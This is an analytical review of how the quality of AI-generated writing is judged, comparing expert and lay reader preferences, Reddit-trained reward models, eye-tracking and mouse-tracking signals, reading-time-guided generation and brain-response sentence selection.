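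AI texts did well when they had the features readers favoured. Human and AI film synopses had similar features, and the students' favourites had features common to both. The features of Pron's synopses and GPT-4's barely overlapped, and the critics' favourites all had features typical of Pron's.

This explanation is plausible, but both the readers and the texts varied across the five datasets, so their effects cannot be separated. The business students read synopses of about 80 words, while the *New Yorker* comparison used stories of 1,000 words or more. Readers have little chance to show a taste for thematic variety in 80 words, so the split between the two groups may partly reflect the difference in texts. A synopsis from a film database is also easier to beat than a *New Yorker* story. The crowd workers fell into the same group as the business students but still preferred human stories,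 probably because the older generators wrote badly. The 23% among creative writing students also depends on which models the study included, because it pools strong and weak ones. GPT-4 alone outscored the human writers on most criteria.

### Experts and lay readers on the same excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a cleaner test because both kinds of reader were given the same texts. The experts were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, who wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the excerpt's content.

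This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt. Three of the experts, who never judged their own work, and 19 college-educated lay readers compared each pair without knowing which excerpt was AI-generated. They chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut each author's complete works into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left out the passages on which the test was based. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the readers compared with three human ones.

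| AI excerpts | Readers | AI chosen for style | AI chosen for quality | Kappa for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 29% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Lay readers | 51% | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 74% | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Lay readers | 80% | 70% | 0.12 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise odds ratios, which look more dramatic than these percentages. They divide the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that readers chose the human one. With only two options, the second is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. For example, a 74% share means odds of 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.85 and a ratio of about 8.1. The table's shares for the prompted excerpts come from reversing this calculation. The experts' ratio of 0.13 for quality, described in the paper as an eight-fold preference for human writing, means they chose the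 human excerpt 73% of the time.

Experts and lay readers judged the same pairs of prompted excerpts, so their disagreement reflects a real difference between the two groups. A developer who chose between human and AI writing by lay readers' votes would have picked the kind that experts liked less. The experts' verdict on the fine-tuned excerpts shows that they were not rejecting AI writing as such.

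Fine-tuning removed many of the signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like, while lay readers' choices depended little on this rating. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute about 16% of the effect on experts to clichés, and about 25% to clichés and two other stylistic features combined, which leaves most of it unexplained. The fine-tuning used the authors' books and no reader judgements, so the improvement cannot come from a model learning to exploit these readers' mistakes.

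The experts' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts was modest, at 58% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%), and was based on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author. The human writers were imitating another author and following a set outline, so the study does not compare AI with their own best work. Short excerpts also leave out plot and structure, which matter over a whole story or novel.

The kappas measure how far readers agreed on individual pairs, which the percentages do not show. The experts chose the AI version of the fine-tuned excerpts only 58% of the time, but they largely agreed on the pairs in which it was better. Lay readers had a clearer overall preference for AI but a kappa of only 0.12. Kappa would average zero, despite a clear overall preference, if every lay reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI version of any pair, or if 70% of them always chose it and the rest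 never did. The low kappa therefore does not show whether lay readers were indecisive or had firm but opposite tastes.

### The New York Times quiz

The same ambiguity affects a much larger comparison. In early 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of the *New York Times* published a blind quiz that asked readers which of two short passages they preferred. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a blog post about the quiz, describes its five questions. Each paired a passage by a well-known author with a version that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after seeing the original.

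When the post was written, Claude's passage had won 65% of the choices against Carl Sagan's science writing, 50% against Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, 49% against Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, 48% against Elizabeth Bishop's poem "The Fish" and 44% against Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*. The average was 51%. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz as support for their findings, report 54% among more than 86,000 readers, perhaps from a later count.

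With 86,000 readers, random error in the total is a fraction of a percentage point, but a large sample does not remove selection bias. The readers chose to take the quiz, so they were probably more interested in AI or in writing than most people. They knew that one passage in each pair came from a machine, and some must have recognised the famous ones. Readers who wanted to vote for the human might have tried to guess which passage that was. In Sears and Weisberg's study, however, people identified the human author only 40% to 52% of the time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, although those with more experience of AI did better.

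The choice of passages matters as much as the choice of people. Without the Sagan pair, Claude's average falls from 51% to 48%, so one different science passage could have reversed the headline result. FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now. The quiz does show that many people, reading a paragraph at a time, do not prefer celebrated writers to a recent language model. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read considers this pattern well established and notes that the preference for AI is consistent but modest. The quiz cannot establish what share of the public has that preference, or whether it would hold over a whole novel.

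It also cannot show what readers would choose in a bookshop, where they may know who wrote the book. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg and colleagues found that people enjoyed a text less when they believed AI was involved in it, even when the words were identical. Nothing the researchers tried reliably removed this effect.

As with Bradley–Terry scores, a near-even split can hide two groups with opposite preferences. The percentages for each pair do not show whether such groups exist, but the distribution of individual scores would help to reveal them. If everyone chose at random, about 3% would pick the human passage all five times and another 3% would pick Claude's all five times. If there were two groups with firm preferences, far more people would fall at both extremes.

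Some readers of the quiz clearly had firm and opposed tastes. The blog post's author preferred the human passage every time. Claude's answer to *Wolf Hall* was about a man who writes ambiguous letters, and the author objected that none of its sentences supports any other. A commenter thought the same passage very good because its own wording was ambiguous in the way it described. Both had read it closely, so neither judgement looks like a careless error.

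### Predicting "the" human preference

Training a generator to write better stories usually requires a single score, and that score requires a model of what people in general prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can predict these preferences. It used pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The story with more votes in each pair counted as the preferred one.

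Votes also depend on things other than quality, and Fein and colleagues tried to remove some of these influences. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar vote totals. They also required the winning story to be the newer of the two, so that it could not have won by having more time to collect votes. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until length stopped predicting the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

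Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf model tested, picked the story with more votes in 73% of the test pairs. Small reward models trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%. Chance is 50%, so the votes reflect some shared taste. Having a reward model write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

However, the result of a vote is easier to predict than one reader's preference. If 60% of readers prefer the first story in every pair, a model that always picks the first story will match the result of every vote but agree with a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. Fein and colleagues had also removed the closest votes, which are the hardest to predict.

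A second experiment was closer to how a developer would use such a model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. In the updated account by Fein and colleagues (2026), the workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This is a lead of about 45 Elo points for the best of 64 stories over the worst, so best-of-n selection with the reward model's score would gain little over an ordinary story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories.

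The fall from 78% to 56% has several possible causes. The reward model was trained on human stories but tested on AI ones, which may have been very similar to one another. The test also used individual choices instead of collective votes. Five other benchmarks consist largely of AI texts and experts' edits of them. The reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four of these and 67% on the fifth, so Reddit users' preferences seem to predict experts' preferences poorly. Fein and colleagues describe their data as the consensus of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

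### Noise to average away, or taste to preserve

Averaging readers' scores makes sense if a story has one level of quality that each reader perceives with some error. If readers want different things from a story, the average hides how their preferences differ.

Training on average ratings can leave some readers with stories they like less. In an invented example, 20% of readers are experts who give story A 9 out of 10 and story B 4, while the other 80% give A 5 and B 7. The averages are 5.8 for A and 6.4 for B, so a generator trained on the average learns to write stories like B for everyone. Giving each group the story it prefers would raise the average rating to 7.4. Only the experts would benefit from that change, because the majority already gets the story it prefers.

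Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, offer evidence that the average contains something worth learning. They trained models on 317 million real-world judgements, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions, in fields from mathematics to fiction. In every field, a model trained on the texts predicted the judgements better than one that used only programs and written criteria. The gap was among the largest for creative writing. Readers seem to share tastes they cannot fully put into words. But their equation puts everything readers do not share into a single term, "noise & personal preference", so it cannot show how much of that term is error.

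The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that research on "preference learning" has made the wrong choice, because it only predicts what will be popular and hardly learns anyone's preferences. One team found that people disagreed about summaries up to 35% of the time, and took this as a reason to replace them with model judges. Gwern thinks the disagreement should have made the team doubt that a single human preference exists. Predicting popularity has succeeded in the mass market but neglects what Gwern calls the "high end". Gwern accepts that kitsch has a place, but objects to models that can write nothing else.

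Disagreement alone does not prove that tastes differ. If all readers shared the same preferences but each mistakenly chose the text they liked less 23% of the time, two readers would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 35% of pairs. Showing readers the same pairs twice would reveal such errors, because each reader would also reverse about 35% of their own choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) argues more generally that the benefit of modelling people separately is limited by how well a single shared model already does and how consistent each person is. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the majority's choices matched individuals' choices well, so separate models could add little. On another dataset, some users disagreed with the majority more often than they agreed.

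This reply is persuasive for summaries but less so for fiction. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' first round, experts and lay readers differed by 30 percentage points on the same prompted excerpts, and the experts agreed with one another moderately well. Random error would not push the two groups in opposite directions. The second round weakens the idea that developers must choose between pleasing experts and pleasing ordinary readers, since both groups preferred the fine-tuned excerpts to the human ones. Gwern, writing about the models of 2024, also argues that the problem is easy to fix once companies care about it. Chakrabarty and colleagues fixed much of it for short excerpts by training on one author's books, at a median cost of $81 per author.

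Averaging within groups of readers is a compromise between one score for everyone and a separate model for each person, which would need many judgements from every reader. Experts are a reasonable group to average, at least for excerpts like these. Lay readers agreed so little that they may not be one group, and sorting readers by their choices, as Marco and colleagues did, may work better than sorting them by education. Each group needs enough raters, and a developer must still decide whose taste to serve when a new user has not yet expressed a preference.

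## Eye movements as a measure of text quality

Some researchers try to infer a text's quality from how people read it instead of asking for a rating. Zarrieß, Loth and Schlangen (2015), in *Reading Times Predict the Quality of Generated Text*, argue that rating a text for fluency and clarity is hard and unnatural for most people, whereas reading is familiar and eye movements are largely involuntary. An eye tracker also records where a reader slowed down, which a single rating out of five does not show.

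### What eye movements reflect

When people read, their eyes alternate between fixations, which are pauses to take in words, and saccades, which are jumps between the pauses. Some saccades go back to words the eyes have already passed. Researchers record these movements and calculate how long the first fixation on a word lasted, how long the reader spent on the word in total and how often the eyes went back.

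These measures are well-established signs of difficulty. As a text gets harder, fixations lengthen, jumps shorten and backward movements become more frequent. Long words and rare words take more time, and so do words that are hard to predict from what came before. The usual measure of unpredictability is surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | preceding words),

where a language model supplies the probability. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10.

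Which of two texts seems to take more effort to read can depend on whether reading time is measured per text or per word. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict reading times, then applied it to 496 news articles and to rewrites of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. The predicted time for the rewrites was 1.2% lower per article but 1.6% higher per word. The rewrites were shorter and used longer, rarer words. Reading time is a less direct measure of quality than of effort, since a reader may gladly spend effort on a good text.

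### The GREAT study

*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eye movements can predict which texts people prefer. For its dataset, GREAT (Gaze Responses for Evaluating AI Texts), 38 students read from a set of 39 texts by language models such as GPT-4 and Claude. The texts came from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers for which other people had already recorded their preferences. Each text fitted on one screen and contained no mathematics or code, and the average length was 65 words.

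Each student read 15 pairs, one text at a time, while a camera recorded their eye position 60 times a second. The student then saw both texts together and marked a preference on a five-point scale. He and colleagues discarded 83 pairs because of unusual reading times, poor eye data or late ratings, leaving 487.

They then used regressions to estimate how a text's score changed with each measure. The score was the MT-Bench label, which was 2 for the preferred text of a pair, 1 for the other and 1.5 for a tie. The regressions therefore test whether the students' eye movements predict other people's preferences. This matters less because the students' own ratings matched the labels 80% of the time.

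| Measure | Went with higher scores | Predicted by He and colleagues | Variance explained by this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time (average time per pixel) | Longer | Shorter | 6.4% |
| Backward movements | More | More | 3.3% |
| Total fixation time | Shorter | Shorter | 1.3% |
| Surprisal of the text | Higher | No hypothesis | 6.2% |

The study's first hypothesis was that people would read higher-quality text faster, and so have a shorter dwell time. The dwell time result contradicts this, but He and colleagues write that it supports the hypothesis and explain the longer dwell time as a sign of engagement.

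Preferred texts had longer dwell times but shorter total fixation times, which is also odd because both measure time spent looking. Both results could hold if the preferred texts were shorter, because readers could then spend less time in total but more per pixel of text. The regressions cannot test this because they do not include text length as a predictor. Surprisal also depends on length, because He and colleagues define it as a sum over the whole text.

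The study's very small p-values overstate how certain these effects are. The 487 pairs give 974 readings of only 39 different texts, and everyone who read a given pair shares its label. The regressions allow for differences between generators and, for the eye measures, between readers, but not between individual texts, so they treat every reading of the same text as independent evidence about what good texts have in common.

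### How much the eye data add

He and colleagues compared predictions from surprisal alone, from the three eye measures and from all four together. They also checked the predictions on readings they had not used to fit the regression.

| Information used | Variance explained | Correlation with scores on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 6.2% | 0.308 |
| Three eye measures | 9.9% | 0.229 |
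| All four | 11.9% | 0.337 |

The eye data nearly double the explained variance, but 88% remains unexplained. The improvement in predicting a single text's score is tiny. Based on the study's held-out figures, always guessing the average score would give a typical error of about 0.47 on the scale from 1 to 2. Using surprisal reduces this error to about 0.45, and adding the eye measures reduces it to about 0.44. These figures may overstate the accuracy of the predictions if readings of the same text appeared in both the fitting data and the held-out data.

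In a second test, He and colleagues trained a small reward model to predict the students' own preferences. With the text and its surprisal as input, it picked the preferred text in 60.1% of pairs. Adding dwell time and fixation time raised this to 63.9%. These figures cover only the pairs in which a student had a strong preference, about 30% of the data or roughly 146 pairs, so the gain amounts to five or six more correct predictions. Two of the four combinations of eye measures they tried gave a statistically significant improvement, but p-values of 0.046 and 0.039 are weak evidence after four attempts. When they trained the model on all pairs, including weak preferences and ties, the best overall accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 51.7%.

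A reward model with eye data is thus still wrong on more than a third of the pairs the reader felt strongly about. Recording more readers would probably not help much, because most of the model's accuracy comes from the text, which is the same for everyone. Asking the students was also quick, typically taking about six seconds per rating. Eye data this weak cannot replace a reader's verdict on a particular text, but they could still contribute to an average over many texts if the direction of each effect is stable.

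### The opposite result in OASST-ETC

The direction of the effect does not seem to be stable. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of responses to 360 prompts. Each prompt was assigned to three people, who read both responses and then chose the better one. They could skip some prompts they felt unqualified to judge. The researchers compared the responses labelled as preferred in the original dataset with those labelled as rejected.

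Readers spent more time per word on the rejected responses, whereas in GREAT the preferred texts had longer dwell times. In the rejected responses, readers' first fixations on words were also longer, and they fixated more often. Each difference was about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences between paired responses follow a bell curve, the rejected response took longer per word in about 58% of pairs. Word length does not explain the result, because the preferred responses had slightly longer words, which should have slowed readers down. But the preferred responses also contained more words, and people may skim longer texts.

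The labels are a weakness here too, because the participants' own choices matched the original labels in only 58% of trials, where random choice would give 50%. Participants therefore preferred many of the responses in the "rejected" group. GREAT and OASST-ETC also used different texts and different measures of time, so the contradiction does not show that either result is wrong. But an evaluator with new texts could not tell from these studies whether longer looks should raise or lower a text's score.

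### Tracking a mouse instead of the eyes

Eye trackers are expensive and usually require readers to visit a laboratory. Zarrieß and colleagues developed a cheap substitute, mouse-contingent reading, in which a mask hides each sentence until the reader moves the mouse over it. The program logs how long each sentence stays visible and the order in which the reader uncovers the sentences.

Thirty-three people read and rated short German newspaper reports of robberies. Some reports were originals. In others, a program had reordered the words, and in some of these it had also chosen how to refer to the people involved, sometimes confusingly. The rest contained severe errors that the researchers had added by hand.

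Reading measures were 97% accurate at identifying the texts with severe errors and 94% accurate at separating the texts with program-chosen references from the better ones. Ratings were 76% and 68% accurate on these tasks, barely better than always giving the more common answer. But the two methods were about equally accurate at telling reordered texts from originals, with 67% for reading measures and 66% for ratings, compared with 50% for guessing.

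Text length may explain part of this pattern. Reading speed is the number of words divided by the time, so speed and time together give the word count. Changing the references could alter the word count but reordering could not, and reading measures had almost no advantage on the reordered texts. Combining reading measures with ratings raised accuracy on those texts to 75%. This is better evidence that reading behaviour adds information to ratings, because length cannot explain the gain.

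### Interest or difficulty

People in this experiment did not read the error-free originals faster than the other versions. Zarrieß and colleagues suggest that readers may spend less time on a badly broken text because they cannot make sense of it. If so, reading time could rise as a text gets worse and then fall once readers give up, so a short reading time could mean that the text is either clear or incomprehensible.

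Long reading times are just as ambiguous. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025) used mouse tracking to record 300 native English speakers as they chose between chatbot responses. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. In one example, a participant lingered on a strange claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it. The recording cannot show whether the participant found the claim funny, or found it confusing but preferred the response for other reasons.

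Participants returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. This resembles the finding in GREAT that more backward movements were associated with higher scores. But about three quarters of the participants who re-read anything finished with the response they chose, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check before answering. If so, the preference causes the re-reading, and the re-reading is weak evidence of what made the response better.

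Pairs of participants who chose different responses had also read more slowly, averaging 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. The slower readers may have found the texts hard or the two responses equally good. In either case, an evaluator who treated slow reading as a sign of poor quality would mark both responses down.

He and colleagues interpret backward movements as deeper processing and longer fixation time as difficulty. Both explanations are plausible, but each could be swapped for the other if the result had come out differently, as happened with dwell time. Comprehension questions, which GREAT did not include, would help distinguish the two, since a confused reader should answer fewer correctly than an absorbed one. Asking readers to mark the passages they found confusing or enjoyable would be more direct, but it would lose the advantage of measuring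 their reactions without asking.

### Differences between readers, and the laboratory

A reader's command of the language also affects these measures. The students in GREAT were non-native speakers on English-taught degree programmes, and their English ranged from basic to advanced. Their fixation time averaged 18.6 seconds per text, or about 290 milliseconds per word. In one of the datasets that Cekini and colleagues used, native speakers reading *Guardian* articles averaged 193 milliseconds per word. The texts and equipment differed, so command of English is only one possible reason for the gap. But a rare word may stop a second-language reader however well the author used it, so a preference signal learned from one group may fail with the other. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026), an experiment in generating text to change eye movements, included both native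 and second-language readers.

Native speakers also read at very different speeds. If one person takes 200 milliseconds per word over a good text and 230 over a bad one, and another takes 300 and 330, the first person's bad text appears better than the second person's good one. Zarrieß and colleagues dealt with this by expressing each time relative to the same reader's average:

standardised time = (time − reader's mean) / reader's standard deviation.

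This requires every reader to read several texts. They suggest starting with some error-free and some clearly faulty texts to learn how each person normally reacts. That is practical in an experiment but difficult with a chatbot user who reads one answer and leaves.

Laboratory reading is unusual in other ways. The students in GREAT wore noise-cancelling headphones, kept still, read very large type and knew they would have to rate each pair. People who read to give a rating may look for faults they would otherwise miss.

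### Predicted eye movements in a reward model

A reward model has to score new texts, for which no eye-tracking recordings exist. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses predicted eye movements. Its method, GazeReward, gives the prompt and response to a model trained on recordings of people reading other texts. This model predicts measures such as the total reading time for each token. A small network converts the predictions into the form the reward model uses to represent words. The reward model receives them along with the text and learns from pairwise preferences in the usual way.

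The team tested several versions of the method on three base models and two sets of preferences. On OASST1, the collection behind OASST-ETC, the best versions raised accuracy from about 66% to 70–72%. On HelpSteer2, they raised it from 53–55% to 59–62%. The gains of "over 10%" that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report are relative. The largest, described as 17%, is a rise of about 9 percentage points, from 53.3% to 62.4%, and it started from a reward model barely better than chance.

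These gains are larger than those in GREAT, even though the eye movements are predicted only from the text, which the ordinary reward model also receives. The predictions may help by adding patterns learned from earlier readers, such as which words tend to hold attention, and this could be useful to a model trained on only about 6,000 pairs. But the extra network might improve accuracy even if its input had nothing to do with eye movements. Repeating the test with shuffled reading times would distinguish between these explanations.

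The recordings in OASST-ETC give some reason for doubt. The researchers ran one of the two prediction models used in GazeReward on the same responses and compared its output with the real eye movements. The difference in total reading time between preferred and rejected responses was 0.20 standard deviations in the recordings but only 0.12 in the predictions, and the difference in the number of fixations was significant only in the recordings. The predictions thus lost part of the signal that was supposed to make eye movements useful. The GazeReward study did not train a generator on its reward model, so it does not show whether a more accurate reward model would lead to better text.

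### Pupils, heartbeat and skin

Little work seems to use pupil size, heart rate or skin conductance to judge the quality of generated text. The closest test is OASST-ETC, which also recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweat. It averaged 3.06 microsiemens for preferred responses and 3.05 for rejected ones, with a standard deviation of about 2, so on average it did not distinguish them.

Other studies use these signals for different purposes. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports almost identical pupil sizes whether or not a news article carried a notice that AI had helped write it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines chatbots that use people's bodily signals to adapt their attempts to persuade them, without telling them how.

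Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, tracked the eyes of 40 people reading health advice and recorded their heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. Some of the advice came from professionals and some from a language model, and the label naming the source was sometimes false. The researchers could predict from these recordings, with 73% accuracy, whether a reader's trust was high or low. People can trust advice that is wrong, so trust is different from quality. Heart rate variability and skin temperature also changed with the label, so an evaluator using these measures would have to hide who wrote each text.

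## Text optimised for eye movements or brain responses

Eye movements predict readers' preferences only weakly, but a developer can still use them to control a text generator. The developer needs a model that predicts how people will respond to new text, and a rule that makes the generator favour text predicted to produce the desired response. Researchers have built such systems for eye movements and for brain activity, mostly to study the brain or to adjust how hard a text is to read.

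### Steering a generator with predicted reading times

In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues used first-pass reading time, which is how long the eyes rest on a word before leaving it for the first time. They trained a small model to predict it from recordings of 107 native English speakers reading machine-written texts. A separate language model, Llama 3.2, wrote short stories. At each step the program took the eight most probable continuations and scored each one:

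total score = log P(text so far) + w × (predicted reading time of text so far).

The predicted reading time is a sum over the words, on a standardised scale where 0 is average. The user sets the weight w. A positive weight favours words that slow readers down, a negative weight favours words they read quickly, and a weight of 0 has no effect.

In an invented example, a sentence can continue with "bought" (log probability −1.0, predicted reading time −0.5) or "purchased" (−1.6 and +0.4), and each word's score is its log probability plus w times its predicted reading time. With w = 0, "bought" scores higher, at −1.0 against −1.6. With w = 2, "purchased" scores higher, at −0.8 against −2.0. The log probability restrains the generator much as the KL penalty does in RLHF, and raising w weakens that restraint.

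One of the six story prompts was about a person who always finishes second. The openings changed with the weight:

| Weight | Opening of the story |
|---|---|
| −5 | "Emily had always been the girl who came in second." |
| −2 | "For as long as she could remember, Emma had come in second place." |
| 0 | "Emily had always been the bridesmaid, never the bride." |
| 2 | "Emma had always been the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up" |
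| 5 | "Emma's perpetual existence revolved around mediocrity." |

Two sentences into the last story, the generator produced an endless hyphenated word that starts "second-best-in-the-back-of-the-pack". Across the prompts, higher weights tended to give longer and rarer words, shorter sentences and fewer words overall. Weights above 3 or below -3 sometimes gave highly repetitive text, because the reading-time term outweighed the language model's probabilities.

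Säuberli and colleagues tested weights of −2, 0 and 2 by tracking the eye movements of 12 native speakers and 12 advanced learners of English. Each person read six stories, two at each weight. Compared with a weight of 0, a weight of 2 increased reading time by about 30 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 48 for learners, or roughly a third. A weight of −2 reduced it by only 11 and 13 milliseconds, respectively. The researchers point out that a text can always get harder, but there is a limit to how easy it can be.

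Readers' difficulty ratings rose and fell with their reading times. Learners also found the stories at a weight of 2 less natural. Ratings of interest hardly changed in either group, whether the stories had become much slower or slightly faster to read.

Most of the effect came from word choice. When the researchers added each word's length and the share of native speakers who know it to their regression, the effect of a weight of 2 fell from 30 milliseconds to about zero for native speakers and from 48 to 8 for learners. The prediction model explained 35.5% of the variance in reading times, compared with 31.4% for a simple regression on word length and frequency. A program that just favoured short, common words might therefore have achieved much the same result without eye-tracking data.

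This partly results from the choice of measure. First-pass reading time depends heavily on individual words, while re-reading better reflects sentence structure. But re-reading is harder to predict, especially for a model that has access only to the words so far. A generator optimised for first-pass time can therefore replace "purchased" with "bought" without simplifying the structure of a convoluted sentence.

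Säuberli and colleagues conclude that their method did not substantially affect text quality at weights of −2 and 2, which they chose because larger weights could break the text. The test used only six stories at each weight, and the regression accounted for differences between readers but not between stories. Reading time is a sensible target for language teaching, where the aim is a text of suitable difficulty, and the difficulty ratings support its use.

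### Sentences chosen to raise brain activity

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues selected text for its effect on the brain's language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language much more than to other input. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers averaged the network's response to each sentence.

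They then ran the same sentences through the language model GPT2-XL and fitted a regression from its internal activity to the brain responses. The resulting encoding model can predict the brain network's response to any sentence. On sentences left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38. Noise in the recordings would limit even a perfect model to about 0.56.

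The researchers used the encoding model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from nine large text collections. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). This is large-scale best-of-n selection, with one drive sentence for every 7,200 candidates. New participants then read the selected sentences along with ordinary ones from the original 1,000. In a smaller experiment, the researchers edited random sentences step by step, using the encoding model's gradient to find changes that would raise or lower its prediction.

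| Experiment | Participants | Drive sentences against ordinary ones | Suppress sentences against ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences, all kinds mixed | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Selected sentences, grouped by kind | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Edited sentences | 2 | 57% higher | No reduction |

The selected sentences changed brain activity in the predicted direction both times, in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. The size of the change is much less certain. With three or four participants, one unusual person can shift the average a long way. The percentage change is also calculated relative to the response to ordinary sentences, so it can be large because that response is small. On the standardised scale of the first experiment, the drive sentences were 0.27 above the ordinary ones and the suppress sentences 0.29 below them, differences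 that seem more modest than 85.7% and 97.5%.

Many of the drive sentences are odd or ungrammatical, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" and "Buy sell signals remains a particular". The suppress sentences are plain and easy to picture, such as "We were sitting on the couch". To find out what the network was responding to, Tuckute and colleagues recruited 3,600 people to rate the sentences on ten properties. The network responded more strongly to sentences that people thought they would rarely encounter (a correlation of −0.41 with perceived frequency) and to those that were hard to visualise (−0.30 with ease of visualising). It also responded more strongly to surprising sentences and slightly less strongly to cheerful ones.

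Sentences in the middle of the scale for grammar and plausibility produced stronger responses than either well-formed sentences or near-nonsense. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that a text must resemble language enough to engage the network, and that the response then grows with the effort of processing it.

The edited sentences often resembled lists of words. The researchers think editing failed to lower the response because the encoding model had never been trained on word lists. Reinforcement learning could also produce text unlike that model's training data, whereas searching a collection returns only sentences that already exist.

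Tuckute and colleagues were studying the brain and did not propose its response as a measure of good writing. They hope that sentences with a strong effect will help doctors locate a patient's language areas quickly, for example when planning surgery. But the experiment shows that if a developer did use the response as a quality score, training a generator to raise it would reward broken sentences, and training it to lower the response would reward sentences about people on couches. Aiming for a moderate response would not help either, because a fresh image and a mild grammatical error could both produce one.

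A better encoding model would not solve this problem, because the drive sentences raised real brain activity. More accurate predictions would only make it easier to find sentences that are hard to process.

### Eye and brain recordings as training feedback

Researchers can also use recordings to train a model, which then no longer needs them. Two experiments did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts. DPO raises the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

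Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used eye movements to teach a language model to judge grammar. Their data came from 38 people reading 153 pairs of sentences, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Each person saw only one version of a pair. Ordinary DPO uses only the label that says which version is grammatical, so it treats a slight oddity and a glaring error alike. Bondar and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

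extra loss = α × cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖.

Here h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal representations of the two sentences, and their cosine is close to 1 when the model represents the sentences almost identically. The lists g₁ and g₀ contain eye measures, such as the number of fixations and the total reading time, and the last factor is the distance between these lists. The constant α sets the strength of the term. If the cosine is 0.9, a pair of sentences with a distance of 3 between their eye measures adds 2.7α to the loss, and a pair with a distance of 0.5 adds 0.45α. Training therefore pushes the model hardest to separate the sentences that readers reacted to most differently.

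| Training | Accuracy on sentences like those in training | Accuracy on other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO with labels only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the extra term but no eye data | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with the extra term and eye data | 80.2% | 79.3% |

The comparison between the last two rows matters most because it separates the eye data from the rest of the new term. The gain of 4 to 6 percentage points suggests that the recordings helped, though shuffling them between pairs would have been a stricter test. Simulated eye movements for 30 more pairs added almost nothing. Longer looks were associated with better texts in one study and worse texts in another, but the method avoids this problem because it uses only the size of the difference in eye movements and relies on the label to identify the better sentence. Bondar and colleagues tested grammar judgements,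 however, so their result does not show that the model would write better.

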